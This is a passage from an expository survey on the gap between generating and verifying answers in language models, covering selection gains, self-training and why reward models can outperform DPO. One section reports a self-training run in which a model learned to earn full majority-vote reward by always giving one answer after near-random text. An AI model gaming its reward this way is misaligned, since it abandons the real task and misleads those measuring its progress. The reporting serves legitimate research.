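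The relative gain rises with model size, while the absolute gain shows no steady trend. For the four Qwen-2 models, the relative gain was 1.6%, 10.0%, 13.7% and 14.3%. Song and colleagues found that it grows with pre-training compute, the amount of computation used in a model's initial training, and they suggest that multiplying compute by a given factor adds a fixed amount to the relative gain. The relative gain rises within each model family except for a small dip between the 4B and 7B models of Qwen-1.5. However, this pattern depends on the verification method, and the evidence comes from only two to seven models per family.

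Growth in relative gain means that larger models remove a larger share of their own errors when they filter their outputs. Checking and writing both improve as models grow, so this doesn't show that checking becomes easier relative to writing. The trend is less regular in models that have had further training. When Song and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on instruction-tuned models, the trend disappeared for Qwen-1.5 and Qwen-2.5 but held for Llama-2. They had chosen base models to avoid the confounding effects of later training, which for some models already includes a round of self-improvement. The trend is therefore clearest in base models, but nearly everyone who uses a language model uses one with further training.

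### Stronger policies make subtler mistakes

When a model judges its own answers, increasing its size changes both the policy and the verifier. To separate the two effects, Song and colleagues paired each model in the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families with the other members of its family. The selection gain grew with a stronger verifier and shrank with a stronger policy when the other model was held fixed.

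The gain may be smaller because a strong policy makes fewer mistakes to filter out, or because its remaining mistakes are harder to spot. The selection gain does not distinguish between these. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) separates them by measuring how often a verifier accepts correct answers and how often it rejects wrong ones. The study used 15 models, each as both policy and verifier, on about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. Each model wrote 64 solutions to every problem, and each verifier read a sample of these, wrote out its reasoning and gave a verdict.

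Mistakes by stronger policies were harder to catch. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. The comparison uses only problems on which every policy made at least one mistake, so the difference doesn't simply come from some policies having easier problems. Zhou and colleagues found that wrong solutions by weaker models often contain contradictions or other obvious errors. Stronger models tend to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason correctly from it, so the solution looks sound.

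The difference matters a great deal for filtering. Suppose both policies are right half the time and the verifier accepts 95% of correct solutions. By Bayes' rule, rejecting 68% of wrong solutions would raise accuracy among the accepted solutions from 50% to about 75%, while rejecting 17% would raise it to only 53%.

Problem difficulty had a different effect. Zhou and colleagues measured a problem's difficulty by how often the 15 models solved it on average. On harder problems, verifiers wrongly rejected more of the correct solutions, but their ability to reject wrong solutions showed no consistent trend. Verifiers reject more correct solutions because they often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. If a verifier's own answer is wrong, it rejects a correct solution that disagrees with that answer. On hard problems, 39% of the rejections of correct solutions contained a mistake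 of this kind.

Checking an answer can be easier than writing one only if the verifier has a method that takes less work than solving the problem, such as testing each step or substituting the answer back into an equation. If the verifier works out its own solution, the answer it was given is useful only for comparison.

Models that were better at solving problems were generally better at checking solutions too, but this held mainly for problems of medium difficulty, where the correlation between the two abilities was above 0.9. On hard mathematics problems, the average of the rates at which models accepted correct solutions and rejected wrong ones levelled off at around 65%, while guessing would score 50%. On easy problems, even weak verifiers recognised most correct solutions.

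Like Song and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues also measured selection gain by the accuracy of the answers that survive filtering. With GPT-4o as the verifier, the gain was largest for policies of weak to medium strength. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B trailed the larger Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points before filtering and 2.5 points after. Over whole datasets, filtering reduced most such differences by 30% to 50%. With strong policies, GPT-4o produced little more gain than Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller verifier, because neither could detect many mistakes.

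All of these results come from models that were well behind the leading ones by late 2026, although Zhou and colleagues found the same patterns with the larger Qwen3-235B. If the pattern continues, a verifier has to improve along with the policy just to keep the selection gain the same.

### Sudoku

If selection gain depended mainly on how easy a task is to check, Sudoku should be an ideal case. Song and colleagues used puzzles on a 4-by-4 grid, in which each row, column and 2-by-2 block must contain the digits 1 to 4. One completed grid in their prompts has the rows 4321, 1234, 3412 and 2143. Checking it means reading four rows, four columns and four blocks, and confirming that the digits given in the puzzle are unchanged. In theory, solving is harder than checking because, as with Hamiltonian cycles, nobody knows a fast method that works for grids of any size.

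Yet most models gained nothing from checking their own solutions. Of the four Qwen-2 base models, only the largest improved. Filtering raised its accuracy on the puzzles by 17 percentage points, from 8.8% with a single attempt to about 26%. Llama-3.1 70B went from 1.7% to about 7%. But Llama-2 70B, Llama-3 70B and Yi-1.5 34B all did slightly worse after filtering, although most of these models had gained from it on GSM8K, where the theoretical advantage of checking is much less clear.

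A task can thus be easy to check in theory even if a given model can't check it. The theory describes how the number of steps the best program needs grows with the size of the puzzle. It doesn't show that a particular network can carry out those steps. Changing the last row of the grid above from 2143 to 2134 leaves every row and block valid, so only the columns reveal the mistake. A short program would find it at once, but a language model has to pick out the right digits from a string of 16 and keep track of twelve checks, and one slip can make its verdict wrong.

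The theory barely applies to puzzles this small. Only 288 completed 4-by-4 grids exist, so a program could solve any of these puzzles by trying them all. Yet the models struggled both to solve the puzzles and to check solutions.

Song and colleagues suggest that the models' training text contained many worked examples of checking mathematics and few of checking Sudoku. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results and did not test it. If it is right, the selection gain on a task depends partly on what the verifier was trained on, and the task's formal difficulty is a poor guide to the gain. The result for Qwen-2 72B shows that once a model can carry out the check, the gain can be far larger than in mathematics. The model's low starting accuracy also helps here, because it leaves far more room for improvement than its starting accuracy of 82% on GSM8K.

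### Facts a model can recognise but not produce

Trivia questions seem to leave little room for a gap, because there is nothing to work out. Song and colleagues expected that a model would either know the relevant fact or not, so checking its answer would add nothing. They tested this on Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into Google. Across 21 models, the selection gain ranged from −2.3 to 0.8 points. However, the models gave only a one-word verdict on each answer, a method that had been less reliable in mathematics, so the experiment doesn't rule out a larger gain with more careful checking.

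Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found that at a certain stage of learning, models can recognise facts that they can't produce. They invented 150 facts so that no model could have seen them before, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They trained eight open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on ten differently worded sentences for each fact. Throughout training, they asked each model to name the cure, and also asked it whether a given substance was the cure, sometimes using the right substance and sometimes a wrong one.

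All eight models learned to recognize the right answer before they could name it themselves. For a period during training, a model judged candidates well above the 50% expected from guessing but could hardly ever name the right answer. With more training, both abilities usually approached their maximum and the gap closed, although in one small model it never did. The factual gap therefore appears only when a model has had enough exposure to recognize the right answer but too little to produce it.

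This is some of the most direct evidence for something like the difficulty gap. Both abilities developed in the same network from the same sentences, and recognition needed fewer passes over them. But the comparison isn't quite even, because a question with two possible answers is easier than one with an enormous number of them. A model that has only weakly learned a fact may be able to answer "yes" to the right name long before it can spell out that name. Whether recognition is a simpler function or just an easier test is partly a matter of definition.

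Later training can reopen the gap. When Davidson and colleagues continued training on unrelated facts, the models soon lost the ability to produce the invented ones, while recognition declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher level. When they instead trained the models on a replacement cure for the same disease, the models began to name the new cure but still accepted the old one. Such a verifier couldn't choose between the two cures if both were among the candidates.

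The same three stages appear in commercial models. Nobody outside the companies knows how often a fact occurs in their training data, so Davidson and colleagues used three kinds of facts that differ in how much people write about them: closing prices of the S&P 500 share index, NBA basketball scores and winning lottery numbers, all from 2002 to 2024. The models tended to reach the stage of both producing and recognising facts that were recent and widely reported, but they never fully reached it for lottery numbers. For NBA games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. It accepted the right score 80% of the time when shown it, and rejected a wrong score 88% of the time.

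Given one right and one wrong score and asked about each separately, the model would accept only the right one about 70% of the time and only the wrong one about 2% of the time. Choosing at random in the remaining cases would make it correct 84% of the time overall. The model looks like a much better verifier here than the results on Natural Questions suggest.

The two results are compatible because they concern different candidates. Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers in their experiment, whereas in reranking the policy generates them because it assigns them a fairly high probability. A verifier built from the same model may score them highly too. Selection can also help only if some candidates for a game are right and others are wrong, so it would add nothing if GPT 5.4 always gave the right score for half of the games and never for the rest. Davidson and colleagues didn't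 test best-of-N, so it is unknown how much the ability to recognise facts would improve results through selection. Datasets like Natural Questions also mix familiar and obscure facts, so an average over all questions could hide a gain on the few that are moderately familiar to the model.

### Stories without an answer key

Stories can't be checked against a correct answer, so measuring the gap depends on someone's judgment of quality. *Rubric Curriculum RL* defines the gap in creative writing as the quality of the story a model selects from N of its own, minus the quality of a single story. This is the same selection gain, with the model's own preferences as the verifier.

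In the experiment, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B each wrote N stories for a prompt. Each model then compared every pair of its own stories, and the story that won most often became its choice. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, compared this choice with five other stories that the same Qwen model had written for the prompt. The chosen story won more than half of the time even with N = 2. Its win rate rose with N and was higher for the 8B model than for the 4B model at every N.

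So there is a selection gain in at least one field where nobody can define correctness, and even fairly small models have it. However, this result depends on GPT-5.2's judgments of quality. If Qwen and GPT-5.2 share a bias, such as a preference for ornate prose, Qwen would appear to choose better stories whenever it chose more ornate ones. Human readers took part only later, when they compared stories from a trained version of the model with stories from the original, so their judgments don't show whether they would have agreed with the original model's selections.

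The paper attributes the gap between writing and judging to search. A writer has to find one good story among a vast number of possible ones, while a judge only has to compare the stories it receives. This explanation may be correct, but an improvement from selection isn't enough to test it.

The same paper also extends the earlier formula for two candidates, p(1 − p)(2q − 1), to answers that differ by degrees:

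$$\text{selection gain} = \mu \times \nu$$

Here μ is the average difference in quality between two stories by the same policy. The judge's skill, ν, is the probability that the judge prefers the better story, minus one half, averaged over pairs with more weight on pairs that differ more in quality.

### Using up the gain

If filtering produces better answers than the policy writes on average, one can train the policy on the filtered answers and then repeat the process. Song and colleagues did this with four Qwen-1.5 models on GSM8K. Each round, a model wrote solutions, judged them and trained on those that passed. The selection gain fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, and it did so at about the same rate for the 7B model as for the 72B model. On MATH, a harder set of problems, it took four rounds. (Part of the early rise in accuracy came from learning the required answer format.)

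A selection gain of zero means that the model's judgments no longer separate its good answers from its bad ones, not that the model solves every problem. For small N, pass@N rose from round toround, so the model became more likely to be right within a few attempts. For large N it fell, which means that even in many attempts the model no longer solved some problems it used to solve occasionally. Song and colleagues traced this decline to errors in verification. If the verifier accepts a wrong answer to some problem, training makes that answer more common, and a rare correct answer may disappear. Pass@N at large N did not decline when they filtered with the true answers, but it still declined when they used the 72B model as a fixed verifier for the 7B model.

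Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, kept the process going for longer with majority voting. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems without using the correct answers. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and a solution earned a reward if its final answer matched the most common one. The vote was repeated at every training step, so the majority answers could become more accurate as the model improved. At first this worked about as well as training on the correct answers, and on two of three training sets its best accuracy nearly matched that of training on the correct answers.

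On the third and largest set, accuracy on new problems peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward rose sharply. The model had learned to earn the full reward by always giving the same answer. After the collapse, it wrote strings of almost random text followed by a final answer that hardly depended on the problem. In the product above, μ had gone to zero. When all 32 solutions agree, the majority answer is the same as any single draw, so voting can't improve on it.

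The product can also reach zero because ν does, which happens when answers still differ in quality but the judge's scores no longer reflect the difference. If training fills the policy's output with answers that the judge overrates, ν can become negative, and selection then makes the results worse.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* tries to keep both terms positive by changing the judge's criteria during training. The judge, a frozen copy of the original model, compares pairs of stories on one criterion at a time. Training starts with whether a story fits the prompt and adds another criterion every 100 steps, such as a coherent plot, believable characters or natural dialogue, until there are 13. Earlier criteria remain in use with less weight. Qwen3-4B trained this way was still improving after 1,000 steps, while a version that scored stories against the whole list from the start levelled off within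 a few hundred. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's story to the original model's 70.5% of the time.

This is consistent with the finding that self-training soon stops yielding improvements. Song and colleagues gave their models no new information between rounds and saw no reason to expect endless improvement. The story-writing model, however, received a new human-written criterion every 100 steps.

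## Why a reward model might add something to a policy trained on the same data

In the summarisation experiment by Swamy and colleagues, a reward model improved a policy that had already trained on the same human comparisons. With 1.4-billion-parameter models, one pass of offline DPO over the comparisons produced summaries that GPT-4o rated above human-written ones 49.7% of the time. A second pass raised this to 52.2%. Following the first pass with a round of online training with the reward model instead raised it to 59.3%.

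### A reward model has no extra information

A basic result of information theory, the data processing inequality, makes this improvement surprising. Suppose W is something we want to know, X is data about it, and Y is anything we compute from X, with or without random choices along the way. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), a paper on information and computation, gives the inequality as

$$I(Y;W) \leq I(X;W)$$

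where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Processing data can lose information about W but can't add any.

In the summarisation experiment, W is what people like in a summary, and X is the set of human comparisons together with the starting model. Training computes the reward model from X, so neither the reward model nor the labels it gives to new summaries can contain more information about people's taste than X does. For example, if people preferred summary A to B and B to C, a reward model will probably rank A above C. This ranking is an inference from the two human judgments rather than a third human judgment.

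Sampling new summaries doesn't get around the inequality, because the random numbers used in sampling are unrelated to human taste. A language model also gets no reaction from the outside world as it writes, unlike a robot when it moves. Swamy and colleagues add that anyone with the reward model could in principle calculate the best policy for it without drawing any samples.

The inequality also has a version for decisions. *Beyond Blackwell* (2026) states that adding noise to an experiment can't reduce the lowest expected loss available to a decision maker. This result concerns the best possible use of the data, and DPO may be far from that. If so, using a reward model as an intermediate step could lose some information and still lead to a better policy.

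The inequality also doesn't account for how much work it takes to use the information. The printed digits of a Sudoku puzzle already determine the solution, so filling in a few more adds no information, but it makes the puzzle easier. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* argues more generally that computation can create information for an observer with limited computing time. For such an observer, the output of a cellular automaton, a fixed rule that repeatedly updates a row of cells, can contain much more information than its input. So the inequality doesn't rule out that a reward model could help, but it gives no reason to expect that one will.

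### When both routes give the same policy

Swamy and colleagues also prove that, under ideal conditions, training a reward model first makes no difference. Let Π be the set of policies that a network can represent with some setting of its weights, and R the set of scoring functions that a reward model can represent. Every policy π also defines a scoring function, the log-probability log π(y | x) that it gives to answer y on prompt x. R(Π) is the set of all such scoring functions.

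Direct training looks for the policy whose log-probabilities best fit the comparisons. Leaving out the reference policy for now, and writing y⁺ for the preferred answer and y⁻ for the rejected one, it finds

$$\pi_{\text{direct}} = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \sum \log \sigma\bigl(\log \pi(y^+ \mid x) - \log \pi(y^- \mid x)\bigr)$$

The two-stage method first fits a reward model with the same formula, and then looks for a policy that earns a high reward while keeping its answers varied:

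$$\hat r = \arg\max_{r \in R} \sum \log \sigma\bigl(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\bigr), \qquad \pi_{\text{two-stage}} = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\bigl[\hat r(x,y)\bigr] + H(\pi)$$

H is the entropy, which increases as a policy spreads its probability more evenly. If every policy were available, the best one would give each answer a probability proportional to exp(r̂). Researchers call this the soft-optimal policy for r̂, because it favours high-scoring answers without always choosing the top one.

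The theorem is that if R = R(Π), the two methods return the same policy. Both then fit the same formula over the same functions, so the best reward function is log π_direct. The second stage exponentiates this, which gives back π_direct. Suppose direct training gives three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The reward model scores them −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30, the logarithms of those probabilities, and the second stage turns the scores back into 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

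The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- Both methods use the same comparisons and the Bradley-Terry formula.
- The reward model and the policy can express exactly the same scoring functions.
- Every optimisation is exact, so training finds the best function in the set.
- There is no reference policy, and reward and entropy have equal weight.

The result holds for any number of comparisons, and they don't need to cover all kinds of answers.

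In a second theorem, Swamy and colleagues include the reference policy again and prove that standard RLHF returns the same policy as DPO under one additional assumption. The network must be able to represent both the policy that would be optimal for the DPO loss and the one that would be optimal for the loss without a reference, if any policy were allowed. They need this assumption because the ideal RLHF policy multiplies the reference probabilities by exp(r̂), and a network may be able to represent two policies but not the policy that results from multiplying their probabilities.

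Since the experiment did show a difference, at least one of the theorem's assumptions must have failed. Swamy and colleagues consider their experiment fairly faithful to the theorem's setting, because the reward model and the policy differed only in the final layer. But that difference alone may mean the two can't express the same set of functions, since the reward model computes its score from a single hidden state and the policy computes its score from the probabilities of all the tokens.

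Swamy and colleagues think inexact optimisation is unlikely to explain the difference, because they trained the offline and online policies with the same loss and settings. The reward model had its own settings, though, including a learning rate ten times as high as the policies'.

Even with exact optimisation, the data can leave many scores undetermined. Suppose people compared answers A and B four times and preferred A three times, and nobody looked at answer C. The best fit puts A about 1.1 points above B, but C can have any score. The theorem shows only that both methods have the same set of best solutions, some with C at the top and some with C at the bottom. The solution a network reaches depends on the kinds of function it tends to learn, which may differ between a reward model and a policy.

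### When a model can't express the right function

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares DPO with the two-stage method when the reward model or the policy is too limited. It still assumes exact optimisation, and also assumes unlimited preference comparisons.

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
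| **Policy can express the optimum** | Both methods reach the optimum | DPO is at least as good |
| **Policy can't** | Two-stage method is at least as good | Either can win, but they tie if they can express the same functions |

If the policy is too limited but the reward model is not, the two-stage method learns the true reward and then finds the best policy the network can represent. DPO may find a worse one, because the policy that best fits the comparisons isn't always the available policy with the highest reward. Shi and colleagues show that in some cases even new comparisons of the policy's own answers don't close this gap.

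In practice, the reward model is sometimes the smaller of the two. Shi and colleagues cite a 2022 OpenAI system with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and a 175-billion-parameter policy. A reward model that is too small to represent what people want will misdirect the second stage of training, a problem that DPO avoids.

If the policy and the reward model are both too limited but can express the same functions, DPO and the two-stage method tie, and online DPO can beat both. However, the online DPO in this analysis gets new labels that follow people's true preferences, whereas the labels in the summarisation experiment came from a reward model trained only on the old comparisons.

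### The simple-verifier hypothesis

The explanation that Swamy and colleagues favour doesn't require either model to be too limited. It concerns how many comparisons each one needs, and has three steps:

1. The true reward is a simpler function than the optimal policy for it. "Simpler" means that a circuit with fewer layers of basic operations can compute it.
2. Neural networks learn simpler functions from fewer examples, even if they are large enough to represent complicated ones. Training on comparisons therefore finds a good, simple reward model.
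3. The second stage returns a policy that is optimal for this reward model. The whole procedure thus chooses only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while direct training has to choose among all policies.

The first step is the difficulty gap, versions of which are much older than language models. Swamy and colleagues trace it to P versus NP and to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell on learning from demonstrations. Ng and Russell argued that it can be better to work out what reward an expert is pursuing, and then plan for that reward, than to copy the expert's actions.

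That argument assumes that there are far fewer possible rewards than possible policies. In standard learning theory, the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate functions, so learning a reward from a small set would take few examples. But reward models for language are often as large as the policy or larger. And if R = R(Π), there are as many candidate rewards as candidate policies, so this theory predicts no advantage.

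Swamy and colleagues mention several possible reasons why a large network might learn simple functions first. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, tends towards solutions with small weights in some settings. Networks also tend to fit smooth patterns before fine detail. Another suggestion is that deep learning approximates Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that favours short programs. The hypothesis needs the tendency to learn simple functions first to be real and strong enough to matter, whichever explanation is right.

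The hypothesis is compatible with the data processing inequality because the reward model doesn't add information, but only makes better use of a limited number of comparisons. In an earlier version of the paper, Swamy and colleagues therefore predict that the advantage will vanish with unlimited comparisons, which would determine the right policy everywhere. If the policy network is too limited, however, the two-stage method can stay ahead regardless of the amount of data. Swamy and colleagues also expect a larger advantage on tasks that need long-range planning, and little or none on tasks where judging is as complicated as writing. They tested the latter prediction.

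### Restricting the search

A third theorem makes the last step of the hypothesis precise. Let R_sim be a subset of the reward functions, and let Π(R_sim) be the policies that are soft-optimal for some reward in it. The theorem states that fitting the best reward in R_sim and then computing its soft-optimal policy gives the same result as

$$\arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi(R_{\text{sim}})} \sum \log \sigma\bigl(\log \pi(y^+ \mid x) - \log \pi(y^- \mid x)\bigr)$$

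This is the formula for direct training, except that the search covers fewer policies. The proof uses the same cancellation as DPO, since the log-probabilities of a soft-optimal policy differ from the rewards only by a term that depends on the prompt. Each policy in Π(R_sim) therefore fits the comparisons as well as its reward does, so the reward that fits best gives the policy in that set that fits best.

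The theorem assumes exact optimisation and a network that can represent the soft-optimal policy for every reward in R_sim. The second assumption is weaker than R = R(Π), since the network doesn't have to represent the optimal policies for complicated rewards. Swamy and colleagues see no obvious way to restrict direct training to policies that are optimal for a simple reward, because it would require recognising which policies those are.

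The theorem holds for any subset of rewards, even though the label "sim" suggests simple ones. The subset could contain only very complicated rewards, or only wrong ones. The theorem turns a restriction on rewards into a restriction on policies, but the reasons for the restriction, and for thinking it a good one, have to come from the first two steps of the hypothesis. If people's real preferences are too complicated for R_sim, the restricted search may exclude the best policy.

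### Checking a path and knowing every move

Swamy and colleagues use a maze to show how a reward can be easier to learn than a policy. A verifier needs to check only that no step in a path crosses a wall and that the last step reaches the exit. A policy that may start anywhere has to learn the best move in every cell.

A small maze has twelve cells in a ring, numbered like a clock, with an exit at 12. The best route from 3 is back through 2 and 1, and the best route from 9 is forward through 10 and 11. If a wall goes up between 12 and 1, the best move changes from back to forward in cells 1 to 5. At 6, where both directions were equally good, only forward still works. The verifier needs only one new rule, that nobody can step between 12 and 1.

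The verifier and the policy also learn from different evidence. If people prefer valid paths to invalid ones, a verifier can learn from paths taken by quite poor walkers, because every valid path shows that all its steps are allowed, though not that they are the best steps. Learning the policy directly would require comparisons that show which direction is better in each cell. With a correct verifier, a computer can work out the best moves without any more human judgments. A reward model could help a language model in the same way, by replacing some of the data the policy would need with computation.

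The example is weaker, however, if the learner doesn't start with a map. A 10-by-10 grid has 180 places where a wall could separate two neighbouring cells, so the verifier needs 180 yes-or-no facts for a complete map. The policy needs the best move in each of the 100 cells, which takes at most 200 yes-or-no facts, since two are enough to pick one of four directions. The verifier therefore has almost as many facts to learn as the policy. Its advantage is that each fact concerns a single step, while the best move in a cell can depend on a wall at the other end of the maze.

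Summaries are also harder to analyze than mazes, because nobody has written down the rule people use to judge a summary. Without that rule, we can't count the layers of the circuit that would compute it. Swamy and colleagues therefore rely on indirect evidence, such as whether a small reward model does as well as a large one.

### Why an implicit reward model may be harder to learn

Although rewards and soft-optimal policies correspond one to one, Swamy and colleagues argue that one can be harder to learn than the other because an implicit reward model has to represent something closer to a Q-function. In reinforcement learning, a Q-function gives the value of each possible next action, taking into account everything that may follow.

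For a language model, an action is the next token. Write s for the prompt and the text so far, and a for a possible next token. The soft Q-value of a depends on the reward of every answer that could still follow, and the policy depends on the Q-values:

$$Q(s,a) = \log \sum_{y \text{ starting with } s,a} \exp r(x,y), \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp Q(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \exp Q(s,a')}$$

A language model's final layer produces one number per token, called a logit, and the model turns these logits into probabilities with the second formula. The logits of a soft-optimal policy are therefore its Q-values, apart from a constant added to all of them. DPO adjusts the logits to fit the comparisons, so it fits Q-values directly.

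Suppose there are four possible answers, each with two tokens. "Red car" has a reward of 2, "red bus" has a reward of 0, and "blue car" and "blue bus" each have a reward of 1. The reward model only has to score these four answers, but the policy has to choose the colour before the noun. Answers starting with "red" and answers starting with "blue" have the same average reward, but the Q-value of "red" is log(e² + e⁰), or about 2.13, and that of "blue" is log(e + e), or about 1.69. The soft-optimal policy starts with "red" 61% of the time, because "red" can still lead to the best answer.

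This sum has only two terms. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and answers of 53 tokens, the maximum length in the summarisation experiment, the Q-value of the first token is a sum over about 10²⁴⁴ continuations. Computing Q-values from a reward means solving a reinforcement learning problem, while converting between Q-values and a policy takes only an exponential or a logarithm. Learning the Q-values therefore amounts to learning the policy, and Swamy and colleagues conclude that DPO still faces the difficulty of learning a generator.

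This is a good reason to think that Q-values take a lot of computation to derive from a reward, but a weaker reason to think that a network needs more comparisons to learn them, which the hypothesis requires. The DPO loss also depends only on the total score of each complete answer, so an implicit reward model can overestimate one token's value, underestimate another's, and still rank two answers correctly because the errors cancel. Razin and colleagues dispute the argument on related grounds, proving that an implicit reward model can learn to judge answers without learning to generate them.

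### Where simplicity provably helps

Swamy and colleagues assume that networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions than complex ones. They cite earlier research in support but don't prove it for the models in question. Proofs of a similar advantage exist for simpler problems, where "simple" can be defined exactly.

Shi and colleagues constructed one such problem. The reward is a weighted sum of d features of an answer, but only k of the weights are nonzero. With n comparisons, DPO's error is at least on the order of d/n, while a reward model's can reach about (k log d)/n. If only 10 of 10,000 features matter, d/n is about 100 times (k log d)/n, ignoring constants. Both models could represent the right answer, so they differ only in how much data they need.

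The reward model achieves this because Shi and colleagues restrict it to rewards with few non-zero weights. DPO can't benefit in the same way, because expressing the reward through the policy can distort its simple structure. This is very close to the simple-verifier hypothesis, except that the method builds in the preference for simple rewards. An ordinary reward model would have to learn that preference from training.

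Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, found another kind of advantage by studying models that learn from examples of correct answers. A question often has many correct answers, and a model that maximises likelihood tries to reproduce how the demonstrator chooses among them, even though any of them would do. With 100 questions and 10 correct answers to each, a single rule for what counts as correct is compatible with about 10³⁰¹ policies, even counting only those that choose evenly from some subset of the correct answers to each question.

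Joshi and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood can fail in this situation even when the set of possible rewards is small. They also give another learning method that succeeds with a number of examples proportional to the logarithm of the number of possible rewards. Assuming a small set of rewards is less demanding than assuming a small set of policies. If the demonstrator always answers correctly, any small set of policies yields an equally small set of rewards that is sufficient for learning, but a small set of rewards may allow a very large number of policies.

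The result doesn't carry over directly to the summarisation puzzle, because it concerns demonstrations instead of comparisons and the successful method is not a reward model followed by reinforcement learning. Also, in Swamy and colleagues' setting, the entropy term leaves each reward with exactly one soft-optimal policy, so there isn't a huge set of equally good policies to choose from.

The set of possible real reward models is also large. Joshi and colleagues note that a network with N weights of 32 bits each can represent up to 2^(32N) functions. For a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters, the base-2 logarithm of that number is about 45 billion, while the summarisation experiment had roughly 93,000 training comparisons. If reward models learn well from so little data, a small set can't be the reason. Something about the starting model or the training process must favour good solutions,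 and one possibility is a preference for simple ones.

### Verifiers and long answers

Another proof favours verifiers without assuming that they are easier to learn. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training a model to solve problems within a budget of H tokens. The verifier-free method imitates n correct expert solutions. The verifier-based method learns from n of the base model's own attempts, each labelled with how good it is. Swamy and colleagues cite this work as further support for their hypothesis, but the two methods learn from different data. The labels contain information that the expert solutions lack, so the data processing inequality gives no reason to be surprised by an advantage for the verifier.

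Setlur and colleagues reward a model for reaching the correct solution quickly. An attempt gets no points until it reaches the solution and one point for every token afterward, so an attempt that reaches it after 4,000 of 10,000 tokens gets about 6,000 points. Their verifier-based method trains a set of verifiers that fit the labels well, then looks for the policy whose lowest score from any of these verifiers is as high as possible.

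The theorem has two main conditions. The base model must be heterogeneous, meaning that its solutions to the same problem earn widely varying rewards. It must also have a reasonable chance of producing a solution clearly better than its own average, which Setlur and colleagues call anti-concentration. They also require the expert to be fairly similar to the base model, since a model can't easily imitate solutions very unlike its own.

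Under these conditions, any verifier-free method can fall short of the expert by on the order of H/√n. The verifier-based method falls short by at most on the order of H/n, ignoring factors such as the logarithm of the number of possible verifiers. With H = 10,000 tokens and n = 10,000 training examples, these rates give 100 points and 1 point. If n grows in proportion to H, the first shortfall grows like √H while the second stays about the same, so the advantage of verification increases with answer length.

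The H/√n figure is a worst case. Each verifier-free method does this badly for some expert and some reward, because imitation treats all correct solutions alike. A model that copies a varied set of them learns the slow, roundabout ones along with the quick ones, whereas the labels show which are quick.

Setlur and colleagues also tested the prediction on the MATH problem set, with Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. They compared best-of-N, using a trained verifier, with a verifier-free method that trained a model on sequences of failed attempts ending in a correct one. Best-of-N reached the same accuracy with about an eighth of the tokens, or about a sixth of the training data. Roughly a quarter of the base model's correct solutions were better than average by the margin they had chosen, so the second condition seemed to hold.

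Best-of-N's advantage over imitation depended on how varied the base model's solutions were. Best-of-N was 4.7 percentage points more accurate on the problems with the most varied solutions and 2.6 points more accurate on the middle group. On the problems with the least varied solutions, imitation was 2.1 points more accurate. The imitation-trained model had a fairly uniform set of solutions to copy there, while the verifier's mistakes and a lack of good candidates still limited best-of-N.

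## Experiments that vary the prompts, samples and labels

In the summarisation experiment, online training with a reward model beat further offline training on the same human comparisons. The simple-verifier hypothesis is one possible reason. Swamy and colleagues considered five others and tested some of them by changing the prompts, samples or labels.

### The basic comparison

The experiment used Pythia, a family of small open language models, and a public dataset of Reddit posts. Swamy and colleagues first trained a Pythia model to imitate human-written summaries of the posts. The offline DPO policy and the explicit reward model both started from this model.

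In the online round, the policy trained on the best and worst of its own 25 summaries of each post, as ranked by the reward model. Swamy and colleagues generated all the summaries before this round began, so the pairs did not change as the policy improved.

GPT-4o compared each policy's summaries of 600 test posts with human-written ones. The table gives the share of comparisons each policy won, over three training runs.

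| Training | Win rate, 1.4B model | Win rate, 2.8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| One offline pass | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Two offline passes | 52.2% | – |
| One online round | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| One offline pass, then one online round | 59.3% | 59.4% |

The fairest comparisons are between runs with the same number of training steps. For the 1.4B model, one online round beat one offline pass by 6.4 percentage points, and an offline pass followed by an online round beat two offline passes by 7.1. For the 2.8B model, one online round beat one offline pass by 5.9 points, but adding an offline pass before the online round didn't help. The 1.4-point difference between the last two rows could easily be chance, since a win rate near 50% on 600 posts has a standard error of about 2 points.

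A badly tuned offline method would make online training look better than it is. Swamy and colleagues spent a lot of time tuning offline DPO and got much higher scores than earlier papers had. They also checked whether online training had merely exploited GPT-4o's preferences. In an earlier version of the paper, they scored policies without GPT-4o, by how well they fitted the human comparisons, with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Adding a round of online training to the offline policy improved this score too.

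In the earlier version, Swamy and colleagues also cut the dataset of human comparisons to smaller and smaller fractions, and the advantage of an online round over an offline pass stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points. That is well above the 6.4 points in the later version, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

### Training on the policy's own answers

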